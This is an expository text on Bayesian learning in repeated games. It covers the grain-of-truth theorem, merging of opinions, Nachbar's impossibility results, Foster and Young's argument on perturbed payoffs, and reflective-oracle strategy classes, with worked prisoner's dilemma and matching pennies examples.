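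But absolute continuity can fail even when a player's forecasts converge to the true probability. Suppose player 2 plays Left with probability 0.65 in every period, and player 1 has the uniform belief described above. Player 1's forecasts approach 0.65, but he initially gave probability zero to every exact long-run frequency, including 0.65. The actual long-run frequency is 0.65 with probability 1, so absolute continuity fails. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* makes this point about two observers of a biased coin.

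### Why the forecasts become accurate

The first half of the proof is the merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which also gives the reputation bounds for undiscounted games. It is easiest to see when neither player randomizes, so that the real strategies produce a single sequence of moves. Suppose player 1's forecast gives this whole sequence a probability of 1/1,000. The probability it gives to the first t moves falls as t grows, because more moves have to be right, and it approaches 1/1,000. After t periods, player 1's probability that the rest of the sequence will follow is

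(1/1,000) ÷ (probability he gave to the first t moves),

and this approaches 1. He becomes almost certain of the entire future, not just of the next move.

Suppose the players randomize. Let Q be the true distribution of play and P a player's forecast of it. After each period, let Z_t be the probability of the moves so far under Q, divided by their probability under P. Under P, Z_t is a nonnegative martingale, so it converges with probability 1 to a limit Z. Absolute continuity ensures that we can calculate the Q-probability of any event by weighting P by Z, and that Z is positive with probability 1 when play follows Q.

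Once Z_t has nearly reached its limit, the remaining moves can hardly change the ratio, so P and Q must give them almost the same probabilities. QuantEcon's lecture makes this exact by measuring the distance between two forecasts as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The expected distance after t periods is half the average of |Z − Z_t| under P, and this average approaches zero as t grows. A further argument shows that the distance itself approaches zero with probability 1.

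Without absolute continuity, the ratio may converge to a limit that carries no information about Q. A player who assigns probability zero to an event that is sure to happen can keep updating forever without changing his mind.

### From accurate forecasts to equilibrium play

Each player now has nearly correct forecasts and, since his strategy was a best reply to his beliefs at the start, it remains one after every history he thought possible. Even so, the strategies need not be nearly in equilibrium. In the example with two unconditional cooperators, either player would gain by defecting for ever, but neither does so because each wrongly expects the other to retaliate. Since neither ever defects, neither discovers the mistake.

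Kalai and Lehrer call such a situation a subjective equilibrium. Each player's strategy is a best reply to his belief, and nothing he observes will contradict that belief. To turn it into an ordinary equilibrium, we can change what the players would do after moves that never occur:

- If player 1 makes a move that his strategy rules out, player 2 now responds as player 1 expected him to.
- If player 2 makes such a move, player 1 responds as player 2 expected.

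Every deviation then brings the player exactly what he expected, and he had already decided it wasn't worthwhile. The change doesn't affect the actual course of play. In our example, it turns both unconditional cooperators into grim trigger players, who are in equilibrium if δ is at least 1/3.

The construction requires observed moves because player 2 has to notice who deviated. It also matters that players know their own payoffs, because player 1 can then judge a deviation correctly once he is right about player 2's response. Forecasts are never perfectly accurate, so we also have to show that small errors do little harm. Kalai and Lehrer prove this in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, which completes the proof. Play resembles that of an approximate equilibrium, although the players' actual strategies may never form one.

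### How the same game can end in cooperation or defection

Kalai and Lehrer illustrate the theorem with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player expects the other to use some trigger strategy g_n. Under g_n, a player cooperates until someone defects or period n arrives, and defects from then on. So g_1 means always defecting, and g_∞ is grim trigger. A best reply to a belief over these strategies has the same form. After any defection the other player will defect forever, so it is best to defect forever too, and a player only has to choose when to defect first.

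We use the earlier payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator) and set δ = 0.9. Waiting one more period before defecting lowers a player's payoff by 1 in that period, whatever the other does, so he waits only if he expects enough cooperation later.

Suppose a player thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is using g_∞, and divides the remaining 90% between g_1, g_2, g_3 and so on, each half as likely as the one before. His expected total payoff is 2.82 from g_∞ and 1.65 from defecting at once. Every period of cooperation makes him more confident that the other is using g_∞, so he never wants to be the first to defect. If both players start with this belief, they cooperate forever, and after ten periods each is 99% sure that the other is using g_∞.

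If both players assign g_∞ a probability of only 1% and spread the remaining 99% in the same way, playing g_∞ is worth 1.10 and defecting at once is worth 1.52, so both defect from the first period on.

Suppose player 1 has the 10% belief, but player 2 is 98% sure that player 1 is using g_11. Player 2 assigns 1% to g_∞ and spreads the last 1% over all the dates. His best reply is g_10, which defects one period before he expects player 1 to. The players cooperate for nine periods. Player 1 is then 99% sure that player 2 will cooperate again, but player 2 defects in the tenth period, and both defect from the eleventh on. Player 2 remains convinced that player 1 was about to defect, although player 1 would have cooperated forever.

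All these beliefs contain a grain of truth. In the last case, player 1 had given g_10 a probability of just under one in a thousand. Play settles into an equilibrium every time, but which one depends on the players' initial beliefs.

The players can cooperate for ever even if neither thinks this possible. Suppose each gives g_n a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)) and g_∞ a probability of zero. Each player's best strategy is still to cooperate until the other defects, so both cooperate for ever. In period 100, each expects the other to cooperate with probability 100/101 but remains certain that cooperation will eventually end. Absolute continuity fails, and the players' forecasts of the whole future never become accurate, but their forecasts of the next move do. Absolute continuity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for equilibrium play. Alvaro Sandroni in 1998, and others after him, found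 weaker conditions.

### When players share a prior over payoffs

James Jordan's *Bayesian Learning in Normal Form Games* (1990) takes a different starting point. Each player knows his own payoffs but not the other's. Both start with the same prior over payoffs, in which the two players' payoffs are independent. In each period they play a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, so each player's move is a best reply, given his own payoffs, to what he expects the other to do in that period. They then observe the moves, update their beliefs about payoffs and play an equilibrium for the new beliefs in the next period.

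Jordan proved that, with probability 1, the players' forecasts of each other's moves converge to the set of Nash equilibria of the true stage game. If the prior is spread out enough, this holds for every combination of payoffs. In 1995 he extended the analysis to players who care about future periods, and showed that their forecasts approach equilibria of the repeated game with the true payoffs. Cripps and Thomas note that he also proved that the game with unknown payoffs has an equilibrium.

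Jordan assumes that the players share a prior and that each knows how every type of the other will play, so they have to learn only which type they are facing. Kalai and Lehrer assume neither a common prior nor an equilibrium at the start, but they require each player to give positive probability to whatever the other actually does. Jordan doesn't require this, and allows payoffs to come from a continuous distribution, in which case the other player's exact type, and the exact sequence of moves it leads to, may have had probability zero.

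With finitely many types, as in most of the games in earlier sections, both approaches apply. In any equilibrium of the game with hidden types, a player knows each type's strategy and gives the true type positive probability, so his belief contains a grain of truth. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, in discounted games where each player knows his own payoffs, actual play then approaches the play of an approximate equilibrium for the true types.

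With a continuum of types, the players' forecasts must converge to an equilibrium, but their actual play need not. *Bayesian learning and convergence to Nash equilibria without common priors* (Nyarko, 1998) gives a simple example. Two players each get 1 if they play (Top, Left) or (Bottom, Right), and 0 otherwise. Before the game, each privately receives an endless list of fair coin tosses. Player 1 plays Top on heads and Bottom on tails, and player 2 plays Left on heads and Right on tails. Neither list contains any information about the other, so each player always expects the other to choose either move with probability 1/2, and both of his own moves are best replies to that. These forecasts form a mixed equilibrium of the stage game, but the lists fix the actual moves in advance, and the players will miscoordinate infinitely often.

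The same difference appears if payoffs vary slightly around those of matching pennies, where one player wants the two moves to match and the other wants them to differ. If there are finitely many types and the true payoffs are exactly those of matching pennies, each player's real strategy must approach an even coin toss. With a continuum of types and players who care only about the present, *Belief Learning* explains that each type plays a definite move, and the choice looks random only to someone who doesn't know the type. Foster and Young show that in some games with uncertain payoffs, rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

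Nyarko also weakens Jordan's assumption of a common prior, but reaches a weaker conclusion. The players may start from different priors as long as, roughly speaking, neither prior rules out anything that can happen. If players care about the future, their forecasts approach a subjective equilibrium, in which they may still be wrong about responses to moves that nobody makes. If each player can also infer something about the other's type from his own, forecasts may approach a correlated equilibrium instead. Nyarko had already proved this for players who care only about the present.

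Jordan explicitly assumes that the players' expectations are coordinated. Kalai and Lehrer seem to avoid this assumption, but Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, calls their grain of truth condition "a weakened form of the coordination in beliefs required by Nash equilibrium". Whether players could have such beliefs without already being partly in equilibrium is a separate problem.

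### What convergence does not promise

Kalai and Lehrer's players converge to equilibrium play of the repeated game, which may be very different from an equilibrium of the stage game, as with permanent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. By the folk theorem, patient players have a very wide range of equilibria, so the conclusion rules out little. Play also doesn't have to settle on one equilibrium. In a battle of the sexes, the players can switch between (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) for ever.

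Learning does not lead to a good outcome either. The players who began by assigning grim trigger a probability of 1% both defect forever and get 0, although each would cooperate if he were a little more optimistic about the other. They have no reason to experiment, because each expects to lose by it.

They may also never learn each other's payoffs, because many different payoffs could lead a player to the same moves. An outsider who can change the players' incentives can learn their payoffs more easily. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, design an algorithm that a mediator can use to learn the players' payoffs by offering them payments, and then to steer them towards an equilibrium she prefers. The players in this section can rely only on their own updating.

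The word "approximate" in the theorem can't be dropped. Kalai and Lehrer had asked whether play must eventually resemble an exact equilibrium, and Levy (2014), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, showed that it need not. In his six-player example, four players randomize at certain rare dates, each putting probability 1/2 + d on one move. They are indifferent between their moves because they slightly misjudge what a fifth player will do. The payoffs balance this error against the product of the other three players' departures from 1/2, so an error of d³ is enough to sustain a departure of d, such as one in a billion for a departure of one in a thousand.

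If d is proportional to 1/√n at the nth such date, the errors d³ have a finite sum, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. But the squares d² have an infinite sum, so a statistician could eventually distinguish the play from that of any exact equilibrium. The payoffs in this example are finely tuned, and Levy leaves open whether exact convergence holds in typical games.

Finally, players may do badly for a long time before they converge. Cripps and Thomas point out that results about long-run play don't determine payoffs from the start of a discounted game, because those payoffs depend on how fast the players learn relative to how fast they discount. In their battle of the sexes, the early periods of (Top, Right) can carry three quarters of the total weight.

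## Why do optimal strategies tend to fall outside what opponents expect?

Kalai and Lehrer's players approach equilibrium play if neither has ruled out what the other actually does. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that players often fail to meet this condition even when they start with an open mind and give some probability to a wide range of strategies. An open-minded player learns a lot, and to profit from it he needs a strategy that adapts to whatever he learns. Such a strategy tends to be more complicated than anything his opponent has considered, even if the opponent is just as open-minded.

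### The argument in matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails in every period. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Either player can secure an average of 0 by tossing his coin.

A strategy is computable if a program with unlimited memory can work out the next move from the history. Suppose player 1's belief about player 2's strategy lets him learn to predict every computable opponent. Suppose also that he has a computable best reply s to this belief, and that s never randomizes.

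1. Player 2 can run the program for s, see which side player 1 is about to show, and show the other. This strategy is computable too.
2. By assumption, player 1 learns to predict this opponent. He eventually becomes almost certain that the coins will differ if he follows s.
3. He would then do better to toss his coin, so s is not a best reply to his belief after all.

Patience doesn't make s optimal. Player 1 learns to predict long stretches of play, so he can't justify losses now by hoping for gains that might come only after those stretches. If δ is 0.9, the next 50 periods carry 99.5% of the weight in his average payoff. If he is 99% sure of losing in all of them, he expects an average of at most about −0.97.

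One of the two assumptions must therefore be false. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996, published in 1997) describes both cases. If player 1 gives positive probability to every computable strategy, he can learn to predict them all, but he has no computable best reply. An opponent who expects only computable strategies has then ruled out what player 1 does. If a program can generate player 1's belief, he has nearly optimal computable replies, but his belief leaves out some computable strategies, because no program can list them all.

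He also cannot consider every strategy, computable or not. For any forecasting rule he uses, there is an opponent who shows heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of at most 1/2, and tails otherwise. Against this opponent, his forecast is off by at least 1/2 in every period.

### How a player can lose forever without noticing

Nachbar also gives a smaller example that doesn't use the theory of computation. Each player thinks the other is using one of three strategies (always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss in every period) and gives each of them positive probability. From the second period on, player 1 does best to show whatever player 2 showed in the first period, and player 2 does best to show the opposite of what player 1 showed. These best replies depend on the opponent's first move, so neither is among the three strategies they consider.

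Suppose both players show heads in the first period. From then on, player 1 always shows heads, player 2 always shows tails, and player 1 loses every time. Player 2's switch from heads to tails rules out both constant strategies, so player 1 is now certain that player 2 is tossing a fair coin. Even after a hundred tails in a row, he still thinks heads has a probability of 1/2, which makes all his strategies equally good in his view and gives him no reason to change.

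Adding strategies to the list would help him notice this particular pattern. But his best reply would then have to respond to more patterns, and would again be more complicated than the strategies on the list.

### The 1997 theorem

Nachbar assigns each player a set of "conventional" strategies. He asks that players learn to predict each other whenever both use conventional strategies, and that each player have a conventional best reply to his belief. If both conditions hold, optimizing players can choose conventional strategies, and Kalai and Lehrer's result then implies that they will reach equilibrium play.

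A set containing only an equilibrium would do, but it would assume what the theory is supposed to explain. Nachbar therefore requires the sets to be neutral, which means that

- they don't depend on the payoffs;
- the same criteria apply to both players, and the names of the moves don't matter;
- if a strategy is in the set, so are trivial variants of it, such as the same program with heads and tails swapped;
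- giving a player more moves doesn't shrink his set;
- for each randomizing strategy, the set also contains a deterministic one that picks only moves the first might make.

Any standard limit on complexity defines a neutral set of strategies, such as those that depend only on the last ten periods or those that a finite program can carry out.

The theorem applies to games in which neither player has a weakly dominant move, meaning a move that does at least as well as every other move, whatever the opponent does. If the players are impatient enough, no combination of beliefs and neutral sets can meet both requirements. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the battle of the sexes, this holds for any discount factor, however patient the players are.

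### Learnability, diversity and consistency

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003; in print 2005) restates the conflict in terms of three conditions. Each player again has a set of strategies, which we can think of as those his opponent considers possible.

- **Learnability.** Whenever both players use strategies from their sets, each one's forecasts of the other's next move become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of the periods.
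- **Diversity.** For each randomizing strategy, the set contains a deterministic one whose every move has at least some fixed probability ξ under the first. And for each deterministic strategy of one player and each rule that translates his moves into the other's, the other player's set contains a strategy that makes the translated move in nearly every period when the two strategies meet. For example, if player 1 may use s, player 2 may use a strategy that always mismatches s.
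- **Consistency.** For every ε > 0, each player's own set contains a strategy that is within ε of optimal, given his belief, after every history he considers possible.

Any two of the three conditions, learnability, diversity and consistency, are easy to satisfy together. The set of all strategies is diverse and consistent but not learnable. A set containing only the strategies of a single equilibrium is learnable and consistent, but in matching pennies it is not diverse. The set of strategies that play heads with some fixed probability in every period is learnable and diverse but not consistent, because the best reply to a belief over them changes as evidence comes in. Nachbar remarks that players with such beliefs each act as if certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

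Under the theorem, no beliefs and sets satisfy all three conditions in either of two classes of games. In the first class, neither player has a weakly dominant move and both are impatient enough. In the second, the players can have any degree of patience, but the most each can guarantee himself with a fixed move is less than the lowest payoff his opponent can hold him to.

The battle of the sexes belongs to the second class. Player 1 gets 0 from (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left), but player 2 can't hold him below 3/4. For any deterministic strategy s of player 1, Nachbar defines an "evil twin", an opponent who plays Right whenever s plays Top and Left whenever s plays Bottom. By diversity, player 1 must consider the twin possible, and by learnability he would come to predict it. He would then expect 0 from s when he could get at least 3/4, so s can't be optimal.

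The twin's moves have to give player 1 such a low payoff that no mistaken belief about what would happen if he deviated could make s look worthwhile. It is not enough for s to be a poor reply to the twin's actual strategy, because a player can predict the moves correctly and still be wrong about how the other would respond to a deviation. The unconditional cooperators, for example, each wrongly expect the other to retaliate.

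The prisoner's dilemma is in neither class. Defection is dominant there, so an impatient player can always defect whatever he believes. Some games have no weakly dominant move but fall outside the second class. The theorem does not cover these games if the players are patient, though Nachbar knew of none in which all three conditions hold.

Giving one player more computing power doesn't necessarily help. Suppose player 1 can use only programs with a fixed amount of memory, while player 2 can use any program. The sets are no longer diverse, but if they are learnable, they are still inconsistent.

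### Do approximation and randomization help?

A random strategy can't be optimal either, even though an evil twin can't reliably mismatch a coin toss. In an exact best reply, a player randomizes only between moves he thinks are equally good, so every deterministic strategy that picks among those moves would also have to be a best reply. But one of these is in the set and has an evil twin, so it can't be a best reply.

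This step fails if players are only nearly optimal. A strategy that makes a terrible move one time in a thousand loses little on average, although always making that move would be disastrous. Except in special cases such as matching pennies, the 1997 paper covered nearly optimal players who use randomizing programs only if they were impatient.

The later paper solves the problem by ignoring moves that the random strategy rarely makes. Suppose a player could never gain more than ε in total discounted payoff by departing from his random strategy. A move that this strategy makes with probability at least ξ can then cost him at most ε/ξ. If he always picks such moves, he loses at most

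ε / ((1 − δ)ξ)

in total. With ε = 0.001, ξ = 1/2 and δ = 0.9, this is 0.02. The resulting deterministic strategy is therefore nearly optimal as well, and the argument about the evil twin applies to it. The impossibility holds whenever ε is small enough, but for more patient players this formula requires a smaller ε.

Players may still reach equilibrium. As *Belief Learning* points out, the theorem limits which Bayesian models we can build, and consistency isn't necessary for convergence. In many games, players who wrongly assume that their opponent plays each action with a fixed probability still end up near equilibrium. But the theorem shows that we can't justify convergence by caution alone. Learnable and consistent beliefs must exclude some strategies that are no more complicated than the ones they include.

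### When payoffs are slightly uncertain

Nachbar's theorem restricts the sets of strategies that players consider. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, allow any beliefs and any way of learning from past moves, but assume that players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. In their example, two people, A and B, play matching pennies every day for snacks:

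| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| **A shows tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

Neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each snack or minds paying for it, and these tastes never change. Suppose first that they care only about the present day. If A is fairly sure that B will show tails, A will show tails. If B predicts this, she will show heads, and A's prediction will be wrong. For both to predict well, at least one must randomize and the other must know the approximate odds.

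But a rational player randomizes only if she is exactly indifferent. Suppose that after ten days B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127. She is indifferent only if her values satisfy

0.127 × (buying a cone) + 0.873 × (getting chips) = 0.127 × (getting a coke) + 0.873 × (buying a shake).

If her tastes are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that they satisfy this equation is zero. Her forecast depends only on her initial beliefs and the moves so far. Ten days allow about a million histories, so only about a million equations could matter on day eleven. Each holds with probability zero, so the probability that she is indifferent that day is also zero, and the same is true of every other day. Jordan used this argument in 1993 to show that such short-sighted players can't learn to play mixed equilibria.

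Foster and Young extend it to players with any discount factors below 1. Their theorem assumes that

- the game is a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives each move positive probability, except that chance adds a small random amount to each payoff;
- these amounts are independent draws from a continuous distribution, made once before play begins;
- both players know the distribution, but each knows only his own payoffs;
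- both optimize exactly after every history.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs and with probability 1, at least one player's average squared forecasting error never approaches zero. Play also fails to approach a Nash equilibrium.

The proof for patient players has to rule out predictable patterns that depend on the history. For matching pennies, it runs roughly as follows.

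1. Suppose both players learn to predict well. At some point their forecasts are very likely to be accurate for many periods ahead. Each can secure about 0 by tossing a coin, and their payoffs nearly cancel, so each must expect about 0.
2. If one player's next move were almost certain, the other would foresee it, win that period, and toss a coin afterwards. This would give him clearly more than 0. Both players must therefore randomize, and the same reasoning applies in each of the next m periods.
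3. A player who is willing to randomize for m periods must be indifferent between showing heads in all of them and showing tails in all of them. If m is large, raising both of his payoffs from heads slightly tips the balance towards heads. So at most one level of these payoffs makes him indifferent, and the chance of drawing exactly that level is zero.

The same problem can arise in other games. Adding normally distributed random amounts to the payoffs of any finite game may produce a game close enough to matching pennies for the theorem to apply, so prediction fails with positive probability.

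Jordan's theorem still holds, because his players' forecasts can approach equilibrium odds even if the opponent has already chosen heads. An outside observer may also see heads and tails in equilibrium proportions.

Foster and Young's argument depends on exact optimization, because a player who accepts a tiny loss can randomize without being exactly indifferent. According to Norman, Yuichi Noguchi constructed beliefs in 2015 that lead nearly optimal players to approximate equilibrium in any finite stage game with randomly perturbed payoffs, if their behaviour varies smoothly with expected payoffs and isn't too complex.

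### Beliefs that already assume an equilibrium

One reply to Nachbar is to give up diversity. In matching pennies, if both players toss fair coins and each is certain that the other does, they predict each other perfectly and neither can gain by changing. But this fails if they have even a small doubt. Suppose player 1, who wins when the coins match, gives the fair coin a probability of 98% and gives 1% each to always heads and always tails. After seeing heads once, he raises the probability of always heads to 2% and expects heads next with probability 0.51, so he strictly prefers to show heads. A player who gives the two constant strategies any positive probability will eventually stop tossing his coin, so the players' beliefs have to be in equilibrium before they start.

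Kalai and Lehrer's trigger strategies for the prisoner's dilemma leave each player to learn when the other plans to defect. Whatever a player believes about which trigger strategy the other is using, some trigger strategy is a best response. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that this stops being true if Tit for Tat is added to the set, because a player who thinks the other might be playing Tit for Tat may want to respond in ways that no trigger strategy allows.

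### Learning only what rational players do

Nachbar's conditions do not depend on payoffs, though he concedes that a convincing theory of beliefs would take payoffs into account. Norman brings payoffs in by weakening learnability, so that players need to predict only what happens when both use particular nearly optimal strategies, rather than every pair of strategies in their sets.

In a coordination game, an evil twin also hurts himself. Suppose both players get 2 from (Heads, Tails), 1 from (Tails, Heads), and 0 if they make the same move. If player 1 always plays Heads, his twin does too, and both get 0 forever. A rational opponent who had learned to predict player 1 would switch to Tails, so player 1 doesn't need to be able to learn the twin's behaviour. In matching pennies, however, the twin wins every period, so a rational opponent would be willing to play that way.

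Norman distinguishes the two cases by comparing two payoffs for player 1. The first is what he can get from a fixed move when player 2 makes her own best reply, and the second is the lowest payoff she can hold him to. These are −1 and 0 in matching pennies, and 2 and 2/3 in the coordination game. If the first payoff is lower than the second for both players and they are impatient enough, the impossibility remains even with the weaker condition. It also remains at any level of patience, for every game in Nachbar's second class, if all the nearly optimal strategies give every move positive probability.

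Learning can succeed outside these cases. Norman proves that play comes close to an approximate equilibrium if the players' strategies stay nearly optimal given their beliefs and the players learn to predict the moves these strategies produce. His main example is a coordination game in which both players want to make the same move. Each knows that the other's strategy depends only on the last κ periods and considers all such strategies equally likely. If κ is large enough, the players have nearly optimal strategies under which they randomize until their moves match and coordinate from then on.

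The players must know a limit on each other's memory, because the proof fails if they know only that it is finite. Norman shows only that some nearly optimal strategies lead to equilibrium, and narrower beliefs can still mislead players in the same kind of game. Nachbar applies his three-strategy example to players who each get 1 if their coins match and lose 1 if they differ. If player 1 starts with heads and player 2 with tails, each then switches permanently to the other's first move, so their coins never match. Both conclude they are facing a fair coin and see no reason to change.

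### Strategy classes that contain their own best replies

Another reply comes from research on artificial agents that learn by interacting with their environment. Leike and colleagues build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and a best reply to a belief that gives weight to every strategy in the class. The class relies on a special way of randomizing, so it only seems to contradict the argument about matching pennies.

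All players can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Given a program and a number p, the oracle says whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is above or below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the opposite. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is consistent with the oracle's rule.

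The class consists of all strategies that a randomizing program can carry out with the oracle's help. It includes a player's best reply, because he can use the oracle to find out which of two moves is worth more to him. If their values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.6 and 0.5, he can write a program that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + (0.6 − 0.5)/2 = 0.55 and ask the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle may pick either move at random.

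The 2016 paper focused on players who don't know the game and did not fully prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's setting. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the full proof. If each player knows his own payoffs and gives weight to every strategy in the class, each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, and play approaches that of an approximate equilibrium, including in matching pennies.

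The class is learnable and consistent, so by Nachbar's theorem it can't also be diverse in matching pennies. It contains translated versions of all its strategies, because a program's output is easy to relabel, so it must lack a deterministic counterpart for some of its randomizing strategies. Wyeth and colleagues note that a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, but this reply may lie outside the class. An opponent who wants to mismatch player 1 can query the oracle to predict player 1's action, but when player 1 is indifferent, the oracle draws a fresh random answer for each of them, so the prediction can be wrong.

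The result doesn't contradict Foster and Young either, because it covers only payoffs that a program can compute. There are countably many of these, so a continuous distribution gives them a total probability of zero.

Players who use a reflective oracle must all share the same one. The oracle fixes in advance how they resolve their reasoning about each other, so it supplies some of the coordination that Nachbar found in players' beliefs. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues show that a program can approximate one with guesses that eventually converge, but nobody can tell at any given time how close the guesses are.

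If the players don't know the game either, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they reach equilibrium. A Bayesian player may avoid a move forever because he thinks it could do permanent damage, and so never learn that it is harmless. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws an environment at random from his posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. This makes him try moves that a strict optimizer would avoid. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best reply then approaches 1. The players reach approximate equilibrium, but they no longer choose best replies to their beliefs along the way.
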